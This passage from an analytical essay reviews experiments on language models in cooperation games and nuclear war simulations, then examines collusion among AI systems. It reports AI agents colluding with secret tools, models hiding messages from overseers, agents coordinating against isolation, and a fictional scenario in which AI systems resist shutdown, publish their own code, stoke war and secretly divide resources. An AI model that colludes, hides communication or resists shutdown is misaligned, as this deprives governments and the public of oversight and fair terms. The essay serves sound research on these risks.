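Suppose the four outcomes are worth 4, 3, 2 and 1 in each period, and payoffs accumulate across periods. Both players will attack in the tenth period. In the ninth, holding back against a peaceful rival is worth 3 now and 2 in the tenth, or 5 in total, while attacking is worth only 4. Two rational players could therefore keep the peace for nine periods. If only the final outcome counts, however, Gemini's reasoning works. The basic prompt doesn't say which rule applies. War began in the first period in 60 of the 80 games with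 a known last period, and a sentence stating the rule might have changed that result, the most striking in the study.

The effect of messages is also odd. The models could read each other's messages only after the first period, but 51 of the 52 wars in the basic game, and 33 of the 34 wars with messages, began in that period. Nearly all of the reduction in wars therefore came before any messages had been read, and the prospect of exchanging messages seems to have had more effect than their content. Some messages were inventive, such as GPT-5's proposal that each side announce an attack one period in advance. In another game, GPT-5 announced that it was attacking. In Baliga and Sjöström's model of an arms race, governments exchange messages before they act, so a fair test of that result would let the AI models do the same.

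### Whether better reasoning makes models more cooperative

Evidence from simple games mostly contradicts the common expectation that more intelligent systems will be better at seeing the value of peace. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) found that models that reason before answering cooperate less in economic games than models that don't, and are less willing to punish players who break a norm of cooperation. In repeated play, reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 reduced their group's cooperation and total gains, even when only some members were reasoning models.

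Tewolde's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* cites a second 2025 paper with a similar result. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found that reasoning models became free-riders in a repeated public goods game, where everyone gains if all contribute but each player does better by leaving the others to contribute.

Later work suggests that reasoning itself may not be the cause. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on four one-shot dilemmas, with each model told to maximise its own points. The newer models all defected almost every time, whether or not they reasoned first. Only GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated about half the time in most of the games. Tewolde and colleagues speculate that developers now train even non-reasoning models on text produced by reasoning models.

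These results count against the idea that capable systems will cooperate just because cooperation is better for everyone. Defecting in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma is not a failure of intelligence, since it maximises a player's own points.

Tewolde and colleagues included a stag hunt as a check on their method. Of the games in these experiments, it is the closest to the one the shared-interest argument describes. Two of the six models, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, regularly struggled to find the better equilibrium and play it. Some of this may have been caution about unreliable partners, since GPT-4o often picked its moves at random.

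### Mediators, contracts and repeated play

The main purpose of CoopEval was to find out what makes selfish models cooperate. The six models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a small Qwen model, and Gemini 3 Flash both with and without reasoning. They played a prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a trust game and the traveller's dilemma, in which two players gain by undercutting each other's price until both end up with very little. Tewolde and colleagues kept the games and models the same, and added one of four mechanisms:

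- With *repetition*, the same players meet again and remember recent rounds.
- With *reputation*, players change partners but can look up a new partner's record. A fuller version also shows the records of that partner's earlier partners, and so on.
- With *mediation*, a player can hand its move to a mediator, whose plan is public and depends on who else has done so.
- With *contracts*, players agree on payments that depend on what each of them does.

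The prisoner's dilemma version of the surprise-attack game shows how the last two work. Suppose a mediator will hold back for both sides if both delegate, but will strike on behalf of either one that delegates alone. If East delegates, West gets 60 by delegating and at most 45 otherwise. If only West delegates, the mediator strikes for West, which is what West would have done anyway. So neither side ever does worse by delegating.

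A contract could instead require any side that strikes to pay the other 25. West would then get 40 instead of 65 for striking a restrained East. If East struck, West would get 50 instead of 25 for holding back, which is more than the 45 it would get for striking too. Each side would then do best by holding back, whatever the other does.

Tewolde and colleagues prove that every mechanism can sustain cooperation in theory. If all players prefer an outcome to some equilibrium of the original game, mediation or contracts let them reach that outcome's payoffs in an equilibrium where nobody gains by deviating at any later stage. Repetition and the fuller kind of reputation also allow this if the game is likely enough to continue. For the simpler kind of reputation, they prove only that no player gains by changing its whole plan at the start. The theorem doesn't rule out bad outcomes, because universal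 defection remains an equilibrium under all the mechanisms.

In practice, the mechanisms performed very differently. In the table, a score of 0 is the payoff when everyone defects, and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

| Mechanism | Score with all models equally common | Score after selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Reputation, fuller record | 0.227 | not measured |
| Reputation, simpler record | 0.321 | not measured |
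| Repetition | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Mediation | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracts | 0.801 | 0.999 |

Models handled reputation badly. They cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record, and more history made things worse. Tewolde suggests that a contract makes the change in incentives explicit, while a record of past behaviour needs interpreting. The models also had no way to agree on a norm for judging one another's records. Tewolde warns that the scores compare particular versions of the mechanisms, so a better-designed reputation system might do well.

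Repetition worked about equally well whether the chance of another round was 70, 80 or 90 percent. This agrees with theory, because the patience condition for that prisoner's dilemma requires only a 50 percent chance. A more informative experiment would include chances below 50 percent, where cooperation should collapse.

For mediation and contracts, each model proposed a plan, and the players voted on which to adopt. A few good proposals were often enough. In most of the games, at least one proposal won everyone's approval 70 to 90 percent of the time. In the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, 80 to 89 percent of the proposed mediators made it an equilibrium for everyone to delegate. In the other two games the figure was about 22 percentage points lower, partly because GPT-4o's proposals tended to fail there. Contracts were less useful in the stag hunt, where they were the only mechanism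 that didn't solve the problem for GPT-4o and Qwen. Tewolde and colleagues think contracts may be too complicated for weaker models.

The last column of the table comes from a simulation in which models that earn more become more common. Without a mechanism, selection eliminates GPT-4o, the only model that sometimes cooperates. With a mechanism, models that cooperate badly become less common, and almost all end up cooperating. This is more encouraging than Heifetz and Segev's result that selection favours tough bargainers, but it requires a large population and many rounds, while two great powers may have one system each and face a single crisis. The scores before selection are therefore the better guide. In those scores, the models miss a fifth of the possible gain even with contracts, which might be acceptable in a market but not in a confrontation between nuclear powers.

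The software running the game also acts as an enforcer. It carries out the mediator's plan and collects the payments, so nobody can back out. A mediator between West and East would need command of both armies, and somebody would have to collect 25 from a state that had just launched a successful surprise attack. CoopEval therefore measures how well models can use an enforcer that already exists, not whether rivals could build one.

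### Telling models how similar they are

Systems that think alike might cooperate without an enforcer, because each can treat its own choice as evidence of what the other will do. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) tested this on nine models. Each model read a score from 0 to 100 percent for its similarity to the other player, then played a one-shot prisoner's dilemma.

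Six of the nine models always defected at 0 percent similarity and always cooperated at 100 percent. They began to cooperate in every trial somewhere between 60 and 80 percent. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80 percent, in 7 of 10 trials, but stopped cooperating as the score rose. GPT-4o gave mixed results at every score. The switching points are approximate because each setting had only ten trials.

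In their written reasoning, the models that cooperated appealed mostly to their own payoffs. Many treated the score as the probability that the other player would make the same choice, and calculated their expected payoffs from it. GPT 5.4 mini tended to treat the other player's decision as something it couldn't affect, as causal decision theory recommends. Kundu and colleagues also cite Anthropic's evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7, which linked greater capability with more favourable views of evidential decision theory. If that trend continues, cooperation between similar systems may become more common.

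Kundu and colleagues computed the similarity score from various tests, including ones of moral judgement, scientific knowledge and personality, but the choice of test made little or no difference to how the models behaved. Gemini and Claude responded even to scores based on random noise. Gemini, Grok and Qwen sometimes cooperated when told only that a score existed but wasn't available. When models read another model's reasoning and then judged how similar they were to it, they systematically rated the similarity as high.

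A military rival could easily exploit this. East could publish an impressive similarity score, wait for West's system to hold back, and strike, which would leave West with 25 instead of 60. Some models also cooperated much less when given the same information as a measure of difference instead of similarity, and cooperation became very hard to sustain with more than two players.

In Chupilkin's basic game, having the same model on both sides gave almost no assurance that the two would act alike. Each model played a copy of itself, though the prompt didn't tell it so. Excluding Sonnet, which never attacked, the two copies made the same final choice in 35 of 60 games, or 58 percent. They would have matched in about 55 percent if every copy had attacked independently at the average rate for the other three models.

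### What the 95 percent figure counts

Researchers have run war games with language models for several years. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues found that most of the models they tested escalated conflicts between invented nations, and a few used nuclear weapons. In the best-known recent study, *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

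On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. The models saw descriptions of the options, without numbers showing how escalatory each was. Sometimes a simulated accident replaced a nuclear-level choice with a more extreme one, and only the side that had the accident knew.

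Press coverage concentrated on one number. AI Frontiers describes the study as finding that models "reached for the nuclear trigger 95% of the time", which makes it sound like a share of decisions. It is a share of games. In 20 of the 21, at least one side used at least one tactical nuclear weapon, a smaller weapon aimed at a military target. (Payne also reports that both sides engaged in nuclear signalling in 95 percent of games, which is a separate finding.)

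An average game contained about 31 choices. If the choices were independent, a 9 percent chance of nuclear use at each one would lead to nuclear use in 95 percent of games, and a 2 percent chance would lead to it in nearly half. A system that rarely recommends a nuclear strike could therefore still be dangerous over a long crisis. But saying that the models chose a nuclear strike "95 percent of the time" greatly overstates how often they did.

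Payne counts three instances of all-out nuclear war. Gemini chose it once. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose something less extreme, and the accident rule turned it into an attack on cities.

The historian Joseph Campo makes the main objection to the scenarios in *Do AIs Use Nukes 95% of the Time?*, arguing that the high rate of nuclear use has far more to do with the prompts than with the models. In one scenario, the models are told that "the side that hesitates faces total annihilation" and that success requires decisive nuclear action. In another, whoever controls more territory at the deadline takes all of a vital resource. Campo points out that American leaders faced nothing so extreme in the Cuban Missile Crisis, and many of Kennedy's advisers still wanted to attack.

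The scoring pushes in the same direction. Each side wins by taking territory from the other, and the more escalatory move gains territory. Fighting wears down both armies, but the winner is still the side with more territory. Threats of strategic nuclear attack count in full only after someone has used a nuclear weapon, so a player that wants its threats to count in full has a reason to use one. The models had very little shared interest in peace, so we can't tell from their behaviour whether such an interest would have restrained them.

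Comparisons between the games are more informative. The only game without nuclear use was GPT-5.2 against itself, which lasted 40 turns and never went beyond nuclear signalling. GPT-5.2 sometimes behaved very differently against other models. It used tactical nuclear weapons in one of its six games without a deadline and in all eight games with a deadline. Its share of wins rose from zero without deadlines to 75 percent with them, partly because its opponents had come to expect restraint. The games with deadlines also had more alarming scenarios, and Payne accepts that the study can't fully separate the effects of the deadlines from those of the scenarios.

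Eight of the 30 options were concessions, some only symbolic, and no model chose any of them, even when losing. The mildest action any model took was to return to the positions held before the crisis, which accounted for about 7 percent of actions. This is worrying because peace through bargaining often requires a side to accept less than it wants, although the scoring gave the models little reason to concede anything. A game in which a negotiated division left both sides better off would show whether the lack of concessions comes from the models or from the rules.

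AI Frontiers argues that leaders will keep nuclear decisions for themselves. That is a good reason not to read the study as a forecast of nuclear launches, but a weaker reason to ignore it, because an AI adviser that never suggests a concession could still narrow a leader's options.

### Asking the same question five times

Payne played most pairings only once in each scenario, so it is unclear how much the results would change on a second try. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea, because each model answered every prompt five times. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, and the company Scale AI ran the project, which asked eight models to choose among fixed options in 151 scenarios. Half the scenarios concern escalation, and the rest concern arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. Jensen and colleagues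 produced 9,514 prompts by changing the country and adding sentences to the scenarios.

On escalation, all five answers agreed only 43 percent of the time. For 24 percent of the prompts, the same model chose a nuclear option (a threat or actual use) in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Consistency varied from 25 percent for DeepSeek to 72 percent for Gemini. But a consistent model isn't necessarily safe, since Gemini also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9 percent of its answers. Nuclear threats were much more common than nuclear use, at 8 to 22 percent.

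The answers varied greatly with the country the models were advising. On average, models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use 31 percent of the time when advising North Korea and about 10 percent when advising the United States. Some of this difference may reflect real doctrine. In one follow-up check, a quarter of the responses on behalf of China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. An experiment that names real countries therefore measures a model's assumptions about those countries as well as its general disposition toward war.

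Jensen and colleagues also added a sentence saying that the crisis threatened the state's survival and another raising the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike. These additions made DeepSeek, GPT and GLM choose nuclear options more often, by 8, 4 and 4 percentage points, and made no model significantly more restrained. This is weak evidence against the shared-interest argument, which is about what happens when *fighting* could destroy the state. The added text says that *losing the crisis* could destroy it, which is a reason to fight harder. The two sentences also always appeared together, so we can't tell which one had the effect.

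Restraint in a crisis didn't go along with willingness to make agreements, either. Claude never recommended nuclear use, but it declined to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven models. This may be partly because the models could only choose to cooperate or not. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of the arms control questions, models picked it in 14 of 24 responses, and all 14 proposed conditional cooperation. This slightly supports the treaty version of the argument, which depends on systems that seek conditional deals.

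### A direct test

None of these studies varies how much the AI system itself would lose from a war. Chupilkin fixed the ranking of outcomes, Payne scored territory, and Jensen and colleagues varied the danger to the state. Tewolde and colleagues used points, as did Kundu and colleagues, who also changed the payoffs. The models in that study adapted fairly predictably, which suggests that an experiment varying the AI system's own losses would be worth running. There is no direct evidence yet for or against the claim that AI systems would keep the peace to protect themselves.

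A good first step would be to vary what each *state* would lose, separately from the advantage of striking first. The predictions come from the surprise-attack game and are thresholds for how sure a system must be of its rival's restraint before it holds back.

| | War costs each side 15 | War costs each side 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise is worth 10 | more than 67 percent sure | more than 33 percent sure |
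| Surprise is worth 20 | never holds back | more than 67 percent sure |

If models follow their incentives, they should be most peaceful in the top right cell and least peaceful in the bottom left. The other two cells have the same threshold, but war is twice as destructive in one of them. A model that held back more often in the more destructive cell, while equally confident that its rival would hold back, would be reacting to the size of the disaster itself. That might be good for peace, but a rival that noticed this tendency could exploit it. The experimenter should also ask each model how likely it thinks its rival is to hold back, since a model that strikes may be pessimistic about its rival rather than aggressive.

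Next, the experimenter could give the model a stake of its own. In one prompt, the model could be told that any war will destroy the data centres it runs on, in another that they will survive, and in a third that they will survive only if its own side strikes first. If the infrastructure version of the argument is right, the model should show more restraint in the first case than in the second, and much less in the third. The prompts should also make clear that West has other data centres and loses nothing extra if these are destroyed. Otherwise the model might hold back out of loyalty to West, and the experimenter would mistake this for concern about itself.

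It would help to ask the model for the smallest share of the prize it would accept for West instead of fighting. The difference between its answer and West's own 45 would show the direction of any bias as well as its size, which a count of wars can't do.

A serious difficulty is that researchers can tell a model in a prompt that its data centres will burn, but they can't make it care. The model may treat the threat as part of the story, as a human player would. Before running the war game, researchers would need to check whether the model gives up anything in other tasks to stay in operation. If it doesn't, a negative result would not be evidence about future systems that might. A model that does would make the experiment more interesting, but its developers would also have an alignment problem.

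The rest of the design should vary the features that have already proved important:

- *The opponent.* Payne's results for GPT-5.2 depended heavily on whom it was playing, so each model should face copies of itself and models from other developers.
- *The horizon.* Some games should have a known last round and others an uncertain one, and the prompt should say whether payoffs add up over the rounds.
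- *The means of commitment.* Neither Chupilkin nor Payne let models bind themselves. A war game could add messages before the first move, then contracts, then a mediator. It could also make the enforcer fail some of the time, as a real one would.
- *The framing.* The same payoffs could appear as a nuclear crisis, a trade dispute and a bare table of numbers. If the war rate changes a lot, the model is responding to the story.

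A test like this needs far more runs than most studies have used. Sonnet went to war in none of its 20 games, but a model that went to war 14 percent of the time would still have about a 5 percent chance of the same result. Ruling out a war rate above 1 percent with the same confidence would take about 300 peaceful games in a row. Jensen and colleagues also recommend shuffling the order of the options, reporting refusals, and checking whether the list leaves out answers that models would otherwise choose.

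Researchers should also analyze models' explanations separately from their choices. In Chupilkin's basic game, about half of the private explanations were about building cooperation, even though 65 percent of the games ended in war. This is mainly because a peaceful game lasted ten periods and produced 20 explanations, while nearly every war produced only two. Peaceful games therefore supplied about 84 percent of the explanations, and counting each game once would give a very different impression.

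A model's explanation can also sound sincere and have little to do with its decision. Tewolde and colleagues saw GPT-4o identify one action as better whatever the others did, and then choose at random in order to "stay unpredictable". A better check is to remove the stated reason and see whether the model's choice changes. If the reason given for holding back is that war would destroy both sides, the experimenter can change the scenario so that war destroys only the rival. A model that still holds back must have had some other reason, while an attack would show that its restraint depended on the danger to its own side.

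Newer models have already replaced the ones in Payne's study, as Payne expected, so any such test will need repeating. A defence ministry's system would also have its own instructions, documents and tools, and could behave quite differently from the model it was built on. Jensen and colleagues recommend testing the complete system, but outsiders are unlikely to get access to one that a military keeps secret.

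## Ask who pays for an agreement among AI systems

Even if tests showed that rival AI systems reliably settle their disputes instead of fighting, we would still need to look at the terms of their agreements. Two systems that can reach a deal and make it hold could use the same abilities against anyone outside the deal, including the governments they work for.

Dafoe and colleagues saw this risk when they proposed the field. Better cooperation helps those who cooperate, but it can hurt the people they leave out, as when bidders fix prices in an auction. They still hypothesize that large and widely shared gains in cooperative skill do more good than harm. One reason they give is that gains in coercive skill tend to cancel out, as when two chess players both train, while gains in cooperative skill add up. The hypothesis depends on the gains being widely shared. If two military AI systems become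 very good at dealing with each other, and their governments get no better at following what the systems do, the gains go mostly to the systems.

### Telling a settlement from collusion

We can tell a peaceful settlement from collusion by asking who gains, who loses, and whether the principals know and accept the terms. The table compares war with three agreements that would prevent it. In the secret commission, the AI systems divert a share of the prize worth 24 to themselves, perhaps as computing power that neither government controls. In the partition, West and East also seize and share a mine worth 20 that belongs to a neutral neighbour, North.

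| Outcome | West | East | AI systems | North | Do the governments know? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| War | 45 | 25 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| Open settlement | 60 | 40 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| Secret commission | 48 | 28 | 24 | 0 | no |
| Partition | 70 | 50 | 0 | −20 | yes |

The secret commission leaves each state 3 better off than it would be in a war, so the systems could truthfully claim to have helped both. But each state gets 12 less than in the open settlement. If we judge agreements only by whether they are better than war, we will approve a lot of theft by the systems.

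A greater shared interest in peace makes this worse. If each state would lose 15 by going to war, the systems can take up to 30 in total without leaving either state worse off than if they had fought, and up to 60 if each would lose 30.

In the partition, both governments know and consent, but North bears the loss. Governments have made such deals without AI. When Germany and the Soviet Union agreed not to attack each other in 1939, a secret protocol divided Poland between them.

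Looking for suspicious gains won't always expose collusion. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) describes experiments in which two of four AI agents could use secret tools against the other two. In Cleanup, a game where agents collect apples and can temporarily freeze a neighbour, the harm came mainly from holding the victims back, whereas in another game, Liar's Bar, it came mainly from the colluders' own gains. An auditor who checked only whether West's system had gained could miss a deal in which both systems kept their governments badly informed.

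Hammond and colleagues point out that AI systems can also collude when their interests already fit together, for example if both want less human oversight. Their developers don't have to intend it. Monitoring the systems' messages may not be enough to catch it. Hammond and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which one model hid a message in innocent-looking text for another to decode. GPT-4 got its message past an equally capable overseer 26 percent of the time, while the much older GPT-2 showed no ability to do this. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that, outside such experiments, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to isolate from one another coordinated without permission.

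Repeated dealings can support collusion as well as peace. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) notes that collusion can be an equilibrium among self-interested agents in repeated games, and considers which human defences against it would work on AI. One such defence is to reward the first cartel member to confess.

Suppose each system takes 12 a year in secret, and either can expose the arrangement for a single reward of 20, after which neither gets anything more. Under the patience condition for repeated games, the systems will stay silent if they value a gain next year at 40 percent or more of the same gain this year. A reward of 60 raises that threshold to 80 percent. But a reward works only if the system wants what the government offers and trusts it to deliver.

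### Two systems that stoke a war, then settle

AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) is a fictional scenario, set mostly in 2027, in which AI systems make a partly secret deal. Elara-3, an American system, is loyal to the United States. Agent-4, also American, and Deep-2, which runs much of China's leading AI company, have goals of their own. Agent-4 lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it and forms an alliance with Deep-2. When the White House orders Agent-4 shut down, Agent-4 publishes its own code and offers its services to dozens of governments, and more than a dozen start using it.

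Agent-4 and Deep-2 then try to start a war. They spread anti-American stories and gain control of weapons in several countries, and Agent-4 also helps terrorists begin making biological weapons. Even so, they put their chance of taking over the world at only 10 percent, and much of that chance depends on turning people against each other.

In December, Iranian drones hit an American company's data centre in the United Arab Emirates, and Russia and China threaten a nuclear response if the United States continues to advance its AI. The United States destroys much of Iran's drone infrastructure but goes no further. Agent-4 and Deep-2 conclude that they probably can't get the war they need and contact Elara-3 with an offer.

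The three systems agree to leave Earth to Elara-3 and divide the rest of the universe. Deep-2 gets 50 percent, Agent-4 gets 25 percent, and Elara-3 gets 25 percent on behalf of the United States and its allies. They design a new AI, Consensus-1, to enforce both a public arms control treaty and this private division. Elara-3 reports everything to the White House, but Deep-2 and Agent-4 tell their governments only about the treaty.

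| Party | Did it know about the division? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Deep-2 and Agent-4 | yes | three quarters of space |
| US leaders | yes | a quarter of space, shared with allies, and later a US-led world government |
| Chinese leaders | no | overthrown |
| Governments using Agent-4 | no | authoritarian ones overthrown |
| The public everywhere | no | a damaged economy, heavy surveillance and the loss of three quarters of space |

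The US leaders consent to the agreement, so for them it is a settlement, but it is also collusion against the Chinese leaders. Even the American public learns nothing about the division, so its leaders agree on its behalf to give up most of the universe.

Agent-4 and Deep-2 encourage conflict as long as it improves their prospects, and they stop when it no longer does. A shared fear of war plays little part in this. An author's note to the scenario describes them as more willing than most people to risk destruction, because the prize is enormous and waiting would leave them powerless.

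Peace depends on several other assumptions. One is that the two sides want different things. Agent-4 and Deep-2 care little about Earth, the part that people need most, so offering it to Elara-3 is easy. If they had also wanted Earth's land and energy, bargaining would have been much harder.

Another possibility is that Elara-3 dreads war and dislikes risk. If a failed takeover would have left the American side with everything, that side gave up a 90 percent chance of all of space for a guaranteed 25 percent. A side that valued space in proportion to its share would accept that trade only if it considered the war itself as bad as losing at least 65 percent of space. As with West's fearful system, a greater dread of war leads to worse terms.

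These generous terms also help explain the earlier aggression. Agent-4 and Deep-2 could demand three quarters of space only because they had made themselves dangerous. If rivals will concede a lot to avoid a war, a system with little to lose has a reason to acquire the means to start one.

Finally, the deal has to survive until the parties can enforce it. Building enough chips to run Consensus-1 takes most of a year, during which governments shut down about 90 percent of the world's AI computing power and search for hidden data centres. The author thinks the deal could plausibly collapse into a world war, and chose the peaceful branch largely because it was easier to model. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project finds the sequence a bit too fast and too optimistic. He suggests that the United States might have kept racing and won everything, or that a third world war might have broken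 out.

We therefore can't use the scenario to estimate how likely peace is. It is useful because each step follows from the systems' goals, which never change. An observer who saw only the treaty might conclude that Agent-4 and Deep-2 valued stability, although they had been trying to start a war a few weeks earlier.

### Whether the peace would include people

AI systems could be at peace with one another and still be in conflict with people. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies the bargaining model of war to people and AI systems of roughly human power, and argues that the usual obstacles to a deal would be especially serious between them.

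- *Information.* People find it hard to measure what AI systems can do, and there are no earlier wars of this kind to learn from. Leaders who think of AI as a tool may feel certain of victory.
- *Shifts in power.* AI systems may improve quickly and in sudden jumps. Some compromises would themselves shift power, since a right to self-improvement makes a system stronger and an off-switch makes it weaker.
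- *Missing focal points.* Human enemies sometimes limit a war by respecting obvious boundaries, such as a coastline or the difference between soldiers and civilians. AI systems may have no cities or civilians to spare in return.

Goldstein treats the choice between limited and total war as a stag hunt. Each side gets 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total one. If only one side holds back, it gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. With these payoffs, a side should hold back only if it is more than 50 percent sure that its enemy will too. Familiar boundaries help give it that confidence.

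Rival AI systems might find it easier to deal with each other than with people. They may reason in similar ways and at similar speeds, and they might be able to inspect each other's code, which they can't do with people. So if two AI systems can keep a bargain with each other, that is only weak evidence that either would keep one with us.

Some of Goldstein's proposals would bring AI systems closer to people, for example by trading with them, giving them a political role or granting them territory in Antarctica. Others would make it harder for AI systems to act together. Developers could build them on very different designs, or governments could give each system a strong national identity. These last proposals conflict with the shared-interest argument. They would make AI systems less able to unite against a government, but they might also make it harder for the systems of West and East to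 prevent a war, so a government may have to choose which risk to reduce.

Goldstein sets aside AI systems far stronger than people, because he thinks bargaining models no longer apply at that point. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, examines what a peaceful bargain would look like as AI grows stronger relative to people. Bargaining guarantees each side only what it would get if talks failed. Once AI can harm people or outbid them for land and energy, people's guaranteed share may be less than what they had before AI existed. An agreement could then be peaceful, waste nothing and satisfy both sides, yet leave people worse off than if they had never built AI.

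In Mohseni's model, people have two kinds of leverage over an AI that doesn't care about them. The AI may lose output without their help, and they may be able to damage it if talks fail. Suppose AI makes the resources people hold ten times as productive. With the payoffs Mohseni uses for calculations, people then need a tenth of all resources to be as well off as before. The AI will agree to give them that share only if their combined leverage is worth more than a tenth of what it could produce with all resources. If it would lose 5 percent of its output without human help, and people could destroy another 2 percent, their leverage is 7 percent, so the AI will reject any agreement that gives them what they need. If the AI's output then grows tenfold and people can do no more damage than before, the 2 percent shrinks to 0.2 percent.

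An agreement among rival AI systems can weaken people further. Mohseni finds that when AI systems compete for human partners, the human share of resources can rise, but only up to the fraction of AI output that depends on people. If that fraction is 30 percent, competing systems might offer people nearly 30 percent of all resources. If the systems agree not to compete, they may offer only enough to keep people working. They could keep this agreement openly and without violence, and people would still end up with less than they would under competition.

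Rivalry between states has the opposite effect. If West and East can supply the same chips, AI systems can play one against the other. In Mohseni's model, human groups that supply the same input each get only what they would get if talks failed.

Once people have no leverage, their position depends on how much the AI cares about them. Let α be the weight that the AI gives to human welfare, from 0 to 1, with the remaining weight on its own goals. If the AI no longer needs people, they can be better off than before AI only if

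α ≥ κx / (κx + b).

Here κ is how much the AI can produce from a unit of resources, x is the share of resources people need to be as well off as before, and b is their welfare before AI, about 0.63 in the model. If x is 0.1, α must be at least 0.61 when κ is 10 and at least 0.99 when κ is 1,000. These numbers depend on the units used to measure the two sides' payoffs, but the required weight approaches 1 in any units if the AI's use for resources keeps growing faster than people's needs shrink.

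That condition may not hold. If people's use of resources becomes more productive as fast as the AI does, x falls as κ rises, and the required weight need not approach 1. The writer Matthew Barnett argues that an AI that doesn't need people also has less reason to harm them. Mohseni accepts this where the AI can get what it wants without taking anything people use, but doubts that it applies to an AI that wants unlimited resources.

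Others hope that law would protect people. The economist Robin Hanson suggests that people could live on what they own if all parties accept the same laws, and Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems rights to own property and make contracts. Mohseni replies that trade gives an AI a reason to respect such rights only while people have something it needs. After that, an enforcer would have to make the AI obey the law, and people would depend on the enforcer's values.

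This reply is persuasive if human leverage disappears, but Mohseni assumes it will and doesn't derive this from the model. New kinds of work for people might keep appearing, or people might keep some way to impose serious losses on AI. Mohseni recommends monitoring how much AI systems still depend on people and preserving people's ability to impose losses on them if talks fail. He also recommends making AI systems commit to future terms while people can still halt the move to more capable ones.

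### Locking in the terms

An early agreement may protect a side that is about to become weaker, but it also preserves the balance of power at the time of signing. When West has a 0.8 chance of winning a war and each side would lose 15 by fighting, both sides prefer a settlement to war only if it gives West between 65 and 95. Once West's chance falls to 0.3, the range is 15 to 45. If the parties can make a settlement permanent, signing it a few years earlier or later could decide who gets most of the prize forever. In the AI Futures scenario, Deep-2 gets twice as much of space as Agent-4 because it has more computing power and the trust of China's government in one particular month, and it keeps its claim after that government is gone.

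Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) argues for signing early. In its main example, the United States and China each have an even chance of gaining a decisive advantage. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. Each country values every tenfold increase in its resources equally, so the gamble is worth only as much to it as a guaranteed 100 units. An equal split would give each country 5,000.

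Under the same assumptions, the gain from a deal shrinks as the outcome becomes clearer.

| US chance of winning | Least the US would accept | Least China would accept | Left to share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

This gain comes entirely from both sides' dislike of the gamble, so it would exist even if war destroyed nothing. A state that valued resources in proportion to their quantity would be almost indifferent between the gamble and an equal split, since both give it about 5,000 units on average. An AI system with goals like Agent-4's may value resources this way, so the gain again depends on whose preferences the negotiators follow.

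Forethought adds that an early deal would leave more than one power in charge of the future, which would be safer than trusting everything to a single set of values. But in its general argument for voluntary deals, Forethought assumes that they hurt nobody else. If two powers divide all future resources, every other country is in North's position.

The main argument against early deals is that people may give away too much before they understand what it is worth. Forethought compares this to Russia in the 1990s, when the government gave every citizen vouchers for a share of the national wealth. Most people quickly sold them for very little, and a few insiders became extremely rich. Leaders who rely on AI advice they can't check could make a similar mistake, and an agreement enforced by AI systems might be impossible to undo. Forethought still leans towards allowing some early deals, and considers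 those between great powers the most promising but the hardest to achieve.

It suggests several safeguards, and each has a weakness when the aim is to prevent a war:

- *An expiry date.* The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 allowed for a review after 30 years. But when both sides know that a deal will end, they may race to be stronger before they renegotiate.
- *A right to cancel.* The parties could let a future AI model void a deal that was clearly unwise when they made it. That model would have to be independent of the systems that benefit from the deal.
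- *A cap.* Forethought suggests that individuals might commit no more than, say, 10 percent of their future resources. If West and East did the same, they would still have 90 of the original 100 to fight over, and war would still be worth 39 to West.

They could also fix a minimum for each side and leave the rest open. In the earlier example with one prize today and another later, West took all of today's prize and needed a guarantee of 45 from the later one to keep the peace. East could get 55 from a later war, so the two minimums add up to the whole prize. If each side would lose 30 in a war instead of 15, West needs only 30 and East could get only 40 by fighting. Their greater shared interest in peace lets them leave 30 undecided, for later generations or for countries that had no part in the agreement.
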